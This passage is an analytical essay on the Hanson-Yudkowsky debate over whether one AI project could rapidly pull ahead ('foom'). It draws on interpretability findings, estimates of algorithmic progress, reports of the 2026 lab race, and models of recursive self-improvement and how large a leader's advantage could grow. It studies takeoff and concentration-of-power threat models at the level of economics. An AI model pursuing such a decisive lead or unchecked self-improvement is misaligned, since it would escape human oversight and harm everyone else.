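Researchers can also examine a trained network to see whether it contains many tricks or a few general methods. The answer is mixed even for simple arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) traced the calculation to a small share of the models' neurons. Each neuron followed a simple rule, such as responding when one of the numbers fell within a certain range. This "bag of heuristics", with no single procedure for adding, explained most of the models' accuracy.

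Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found more order, though Nikankin's team had also studied two of their three models. The models represented each number as a point on a helix, combining its position on a line with its position on several circles. A circle that repeats every ten numbers, for instance, keeps track of the last digit. To add two numbers, a model in effect turned a clock hand by the first amount and then by the second.

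The two accounts may partly describe the same thing. A neuron that responds to every number ending in 3 could be one piece of the circle that repeats every ten, even though it looks like a narrow rule on its own. If so, the number of modules a researcher finds depends on how closely they look, and counting modules is a poor way to settle Hanson's dispute with Yudkowsky.

Nobody has yet given a complete account of how a large language model works, which is unsurprising if a mind is a mass of detail, as Hanson thinks. But this difficulty doesn't prove that the detail is incompressible. The digits of pi look patternless too, yet a short program can generate them. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, took apart a small network that had learned to add numbers and take the remainder. Its parameters looked like a jumble until the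 team worked out that the network was using a few rotations and standard trigonometric identities.

AlphaGo Zero is an even clearer case. In principle, someone could reproduce every parameter from the rules of Go, the training program and a record of its random choices, and a short program could generate those choices. The network is therefore highly compressible in the mathematical sense. But nobody knows how to get the parameters without something like the three days of training, so the detail is still hard to obtain in Hanson's economic sense.

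### Who expected this?

In a 2021 discussion with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, Yudkowsky claimed that GPT-3 supported his view over Hanson's. By his account, he had argued that people can design cars without a "Car Design Cortex", while Hanson had expected AIs to need separate training in many fields, with little learned in one carrying over to another. Reality was "far to the Eliezer side of Eliezer", he said, because GPT-3 was simpler and more general than even he had expected.

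Yudkowsky is right that GPT-3 fits badly with Hanson's picture, but the published debate contains no clear prediction of anything like it, and the argument about car design doesn't appear there. Yudkowsky did say that human-level work in a field such as biology would need a mind able to learn many other jobs, but a system can have that breadth without having a simple design. He also said that a few deep insights would be enough, but a few insights can still lead to a complicated machine, as they did with rockets. GPT-3 also learned from an enormous store of human writing, which is awkward for Yudkowsky because he had just praised a program for discarding human knowledge.

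Hanson's forecasts were clearer, and they look worse now than when he made them. In July 2014 he wrote that software might rival human abilities "in centuries". In 2019 he told AI Impacts that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, perhaps several, and that the AI boom of the time looked much like earlier ones. In a 2023 summary of his views, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he still expected the economy's next great acceleration within "the next few centuries".

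The forecast of a century now looks far too long, though nobody can call it strictly false while AI still can't do every job. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score, and AI has since solved research problems that had been open for decades. By December 2026, programmers routinely handed whole tasks to AI agents.

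The error is informative because of how Hanson made the forecast. He trusted researchers who had spent decades in one part of AI to judge how far it had come, then extended the past rate of progress. This works if each field has to advance through its own discoveries, but not if one method starts to improve translation, programming and mathematics together. Hanson warned in 2019 that past experience would stop being relevant "if the regime would change", and the move to large general learners was such a change.

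He also told AI Impacts that he might be persuaded architecture matters if a better one brought a tenfold or hundredfold improvement, which would let one project leap ahead. A 10% improvement would change little. The gap between entering knowledge by hand and learning it from text is surely larger than that tenfold or hundredfold improvement. Two well-designed networks trained on the same text usually differ by much less, and most of the leading AI companies now use variants of the same design.

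The learning process contains detail of its own. Developers have to choose the mixture of text, keep thousands of chips running and prepare tasks for later training. Google's 2023 report on its PaLM 2 model credited 18 people for work on data, more than for architecture, and OpenAI's Sam Altman attributed GPT-4's gains over its predecessor to a great many small improvements. This is the kind of steady, costly work Hanson described, but there is far less of it than if engineers had to build every skill. A model can learn billions of parameters that no theory supplies in advance, using a method short enough for a small team to write and for every rival to copy.

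## Does detail stop one project from pulling ahead?

A method that every rival can copy gives nobody much of a lead. Hanson had made a similar point shortly before "Irreducible Detail", in a longer post about Bostrom's book. Bostrom had graphed a single AI project rising from the ability of one human to that of all humanity combined. Past a "crossover" point, the system does most of the work of improving itself. Hanson noticed that the line for the rest of humanity was flat, as if nobody else's tools improved in the meantime and the project shared none of its own.

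To follow that path, a project with a tiny share of the world's resources has to become better at software innovation than everyone else put together. Hanson asked how it could, since the others are already innovating as well as they can. Better software may help people write still better software, but if that feedback works nearly as strongly outside the project as inside it, everyone speeds up and the project gains little on the rest. Keeping its discoveries secret would stop others from building on them, but the project would lose the income from selling them.

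He added that a system with broad ability "probably needs thousands of good modules", far more innovation than a project the size of those behind the first nuclear weapons or rockets could produce. He compared this to industry, which took thousands of inventions spread over thousands of places. Someone in the year 1000 who knew only that "industry" was coming and involved iron and coal might picture a blacksmith forging an industry by himself and brandishing it in the town square until everyone submitted.

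The argument about modules has held up less well than the one about feedback. A single training run now produces many skills, and a better training method improves many of them at once. The feedback argument doesn't depend on modules, so it would hold even if intelligence had a one-line formula, provided that rivals got the formula in time.

A commenter on the post asked how many copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would match all the world's other AI researchers, and guessed fewer than ten, perhaps one. Nobody knows the answer, but it matters more than the number of modules because it determines how much a small advantage in ability helps.

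Hanson expects fast growth but doubts that it will be local, meaning concentrated in one project. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that good ideas become harder to find, so self-improving AI may soon run into diminishing returns. If he is right, growth will not be fast, however many projects share in it.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give a condition for fast growth. With staff and computers held fixed, AI progress speeds itself up only if

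a + b × c > 1

Each letter is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. Here a is the effect of existing algorithmic efficiency on the rate of new improvements, b is the effect of AI capability on that rate, and c is the effect of efficiency on capability. As Thorstad points out, a is well below 1 in older industries. If a were 0.4, b × c would have to exceed 0.6 to meet the condition. The condition could hold for one company alone or for fifty at once, so it can't settle Hanson's question of whether one project would pull ahead.

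### How big are the lumps?

Hanson thought one project could jump ahead only if AI progress were unusually lumpy, coming from a few large advances rather than many small ones. He granted in 2016 that a single innovation can transform one firm's product. But nations grow more steadily because their growth combines the work of many firms, and a nation that stopped sharing with others would hurt itself badly. He argued that an AI that could do almost any job would do as wide a range of work as a nation, so he expected many firms to contribute to it.

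In March 2018 Hanson proposed a test. If machine learning is lumpier than other fields, its top papers should collect an unusually large share of citations. He quoted an article in *Science* for the finding that most fields look alike in this respect. Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano had reported the same in *Universality of citation distributions* (2008). They divided each paper's citations by the average for its field and year, and the results for different fields fell on nearly the same curve, close to a lognormal (one in which the logarithms follow a bell curve). If those logarithms had a variance of 1.3, for example, citations would be spread unevenly, with the top 1% of papers receiving about 12% of them, but no single paper would dominate.

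A larger study, *Universality of citation distributions revisited* (Waltman, van Eck and van Raan, 2011), found that many fields have similar citation distributions but quite a few do not, so Hanson's baseline is less uniform than he suggested. He also gave no figures for machine learning and said only that he expected it not to stand out much.

Citations may be a poor measure of how big an idea is. Hanson conceded that they might reflect only a paper's rank within its field, in which case every field would show the same curve however big its best ideas were. Commenters added that companies keep valuable advances secret. *Lumpiness*, a wiki page about Hanson's use of the term, raises the more basic problem that ordinary lumpiness might be enough for foom. Many small insights could achieve little until one more carried the system over a threshold, and Hanson's test would miss a threshold of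 this kind. One of his commenters gave the example of the first atomic bomb, where each improvement on its own left the explosive yield at zero but together they raised it to 22 kilotons.

Tasks can be lumpy too. In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, Hanson discussed Eric Drexler's proposal to divide powerful AI into many narrow services, often from separate firms. Critics expected one unified system to work better. Hanson compared their worry to the old prediction that capitalism would merge all firms into a few giants. So far the critics have been more right about the technology, since one language model now does the work of many programs, but several competing companies sell such models.

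### One very large lump

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured the size of innovations by removing them from a small language model and checking how much more compute it then needed to reach the same performance. Most innovations reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and together they reduced it by less than a factor of ten.

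By contrast, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the older design it replaced, grew as the models got bigger. The researchers extended this trend to the computing budgets of 2023 and estimated that training had become about 3,360 times more efficient since 2012. They compared shares of the total gain on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply.

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of total |
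|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Smaller changes combined | 2.6-fold | 12% |

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that even the second item was more a correction than a discovery, because it fixed a mistake that developers had been making until 2022.

These figures rely on a long extrapolation, since the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters. An earlier estimate put the total gain at 22,000-fold, which leaves a factor of about 6.5 unexplained. Many small innovations could explain that remainder, but even if they explained all of it, the two big changes would still account for about 70% of the total. The study also stops in 2023 and leaves out most of the progress in choosing data and in the later stages of training.

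The transformer's estimated gain is awkward for Hanson because it exceeds even the hundredfold improvement he had said might persuade him. In the same 2019 interview with AI Impacts, he accepted that AlphaGo was a lump but thought it was in line with seventy years of computing. He still gave foom some chance, though he thought many people overestimated it.

But the transformer did not let one project pull far ahead. Google researchers published it, rivals adopted it, and OpenAI used it to build GPT-3. A small team that had discovered it in secret would have seen only a modest benefit, because most of the gain appears at a scale the team could not have afforded. AI can evidently advance in large jumps without the gains being confined to one project.

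### Scoring the 2008 debate

In 2023 a LessWrong contributor scored the predictions in the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate and judged Hanson's record slightly better overall. The contributor favoured Yudkowsky on Cyc and on whether AI would arrive before brain emulations, and Hanson on sharing and compute. The contributor was less sure about the number of insights but leaned towards Hanson, because recent progress seemed to consist of many small improvements. Gundlach and colleagues' results count against that last judgement, at least for the years up to 2023.

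Yudkowsky expected that AIs with different designs would be unable to share what they had learned, and that sharing would be hard even between AIs with the same design. Hanson expected designs to converge, as they do in most industries, and they did. The reviewer also noted that developers can merge some image models just by averaging their parameters.

Several commenters objected that averaging works only if the models share their starting point and early training, and most developers still train new models from scratch. This is a fair objection to the claim that AIs easily exchange knowledge. But rivals can copy the method, which matters more for foom. Developers can also transfer some of a model's ability without access to its parameters, by training another model on its answers.

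On compute, Yudkowsky had guessed that a desktop from 2008, perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as capable as a human's. The reviewer thought he was "quite wrong", since the compute used in machine learning had doubled about every six months between 2012 and 2020 and had driven much of the progress. One commenter replied that researchers in 2008 would have advanced quickly with today's papers, even without today's chips. Another pointed out, correctly, that running a trained model takes much less compute than training it. But an AI that improves itself in a basement also has to learn there.

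Yudkowsky was closer to the truth about algorithms than the 2023 score suggests. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in capabilities and that the company had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations. Yudkowsky was still far off about desktops, since a machine that did 100 billion operations a second would need about 30 million years to do 10^26. Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. That is consistent with his claim about algorithms if the best algorithms help mainly at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found.

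### The race in 2026

The leading public models are close together. In late October 2026, the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, though only selected users had access to it. By mid-November, Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's Gemini 4 Neon third. Astra was three points behind Fable on the Artificial Analysis index, as the blogger Zvi (2026) noted in *AI #195*, and level with it on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The best models that anyone can download are Chinese and some months behind.

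These rankings leave out companies' internal models, so the evidence for a close race is weakest for the models that matter most to foom. Axios (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, reported that both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones. Since both have such models, neither is obviously alone in the lead, but outsiders can't measure the gap between them. Rivals also can't learn from the answers of unreleased models.

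Evidence also conflicts on how much AI speeds up its own development. In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration, according to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026). AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but people still steered or contributed to about 88% of code changes. But in an interview published on 29 November, the lab's Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026).

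The two statements may be compatible, because AI can do a growing share of the work without speeding up overall progress much. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI makes engineering 1.6 times faster but AI progress as a whole only 1.15 to 1.2 times faster. Engineering is only part of the labour, and researchers still need compute for their experiments.

Anthropic may have sped up more. Scripps News reported on 5 November that an independent group had found the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before (*Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). The group was almost certainly METR, which published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that day. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and much of that evidence could plausibly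 be interpreted in several ways, so outsiders can't easily check the conclusion.

Cunningham and colleagues' rough calculation suggests that the feedback can't yet sustain an acceleration by itself. For that, each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They estimated that each point had raised it by about 9% since coding agents arrived, and they thought that figure was rising.

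### What a three-month lead is worth

A close race could still end with one project far ahead if growth became fast enough. Suppose two projects follow the same growth path, but one is three months behind. The leader is then ahead by a factor of 2^(lag ÷ doubling time).

| Capability doubles every | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|
| Year | 1.2-fold |
| Month | 8-fold |
| Week | About 8,000-fold |

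This is a serious problem for Hanson, because he expected an economy that doubled every week to month. A lead that hardly matters today could be enormous in the world he predicted. Growth in AI capabilities has already picked up somewhat. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two.

His best reply is that the lag need not stay at three months. If better research tools reach everyone at the same time, both projects speed up together and the follower stays a quarter of a doubling behind. The leader's advantage stays at 1.2-fold, and once capability doubles monthly, the lag is only about a week. But if the leader keeps its tools to itself, it could start doubling monthly three months before the follower does, and its advantage would grow to about eightfold.

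Even an eightfold advantage over each rival might not be enough to outmatch all of them combined. Suppose the leader starts with 5% of the world's AI research capacity and grows eightfold while everyone else stands still. It then has 40 units of capacity to the others' 95, or about 30% of the total. To equal the others combined, it would have to grow 19-fold, which takes a little over four months if it doubles monthly, or about a month if it doubles weekly. This calculation assumes that capability adds up across projects. If a few researchers of von Neumann's ability can outdo thousands of ordinary ones, the leader would need less time.

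Matching a capability that another developer has already reached takes less compute as methods improve. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimated that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a follower could match the leader's performance of three months earlier with about 64% of the compute. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimated a yearly reduction of 16-fold to 60-fold for capabilities that someone has already reached, which would lower the follower's share to between 50% and about 36%. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* objected that most of that result came from a few unusually inefficient models. Under any of these estimates, the follower still has to learn or rediscover the methods, and the leader makes further progress in the meantime.

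Limited compute could slow the leader down. An AI that thinks of better algorithms needs chips to test them, and nobody can double the supply of chips every month, so capability may never double that fast either. But scarcity also favors whoever already owns the most chips, especially if the best algorithms work best at large scale. A sudden leap by a small project is therefore unlikely, but one of a few very large companies could more plausibly pull away.
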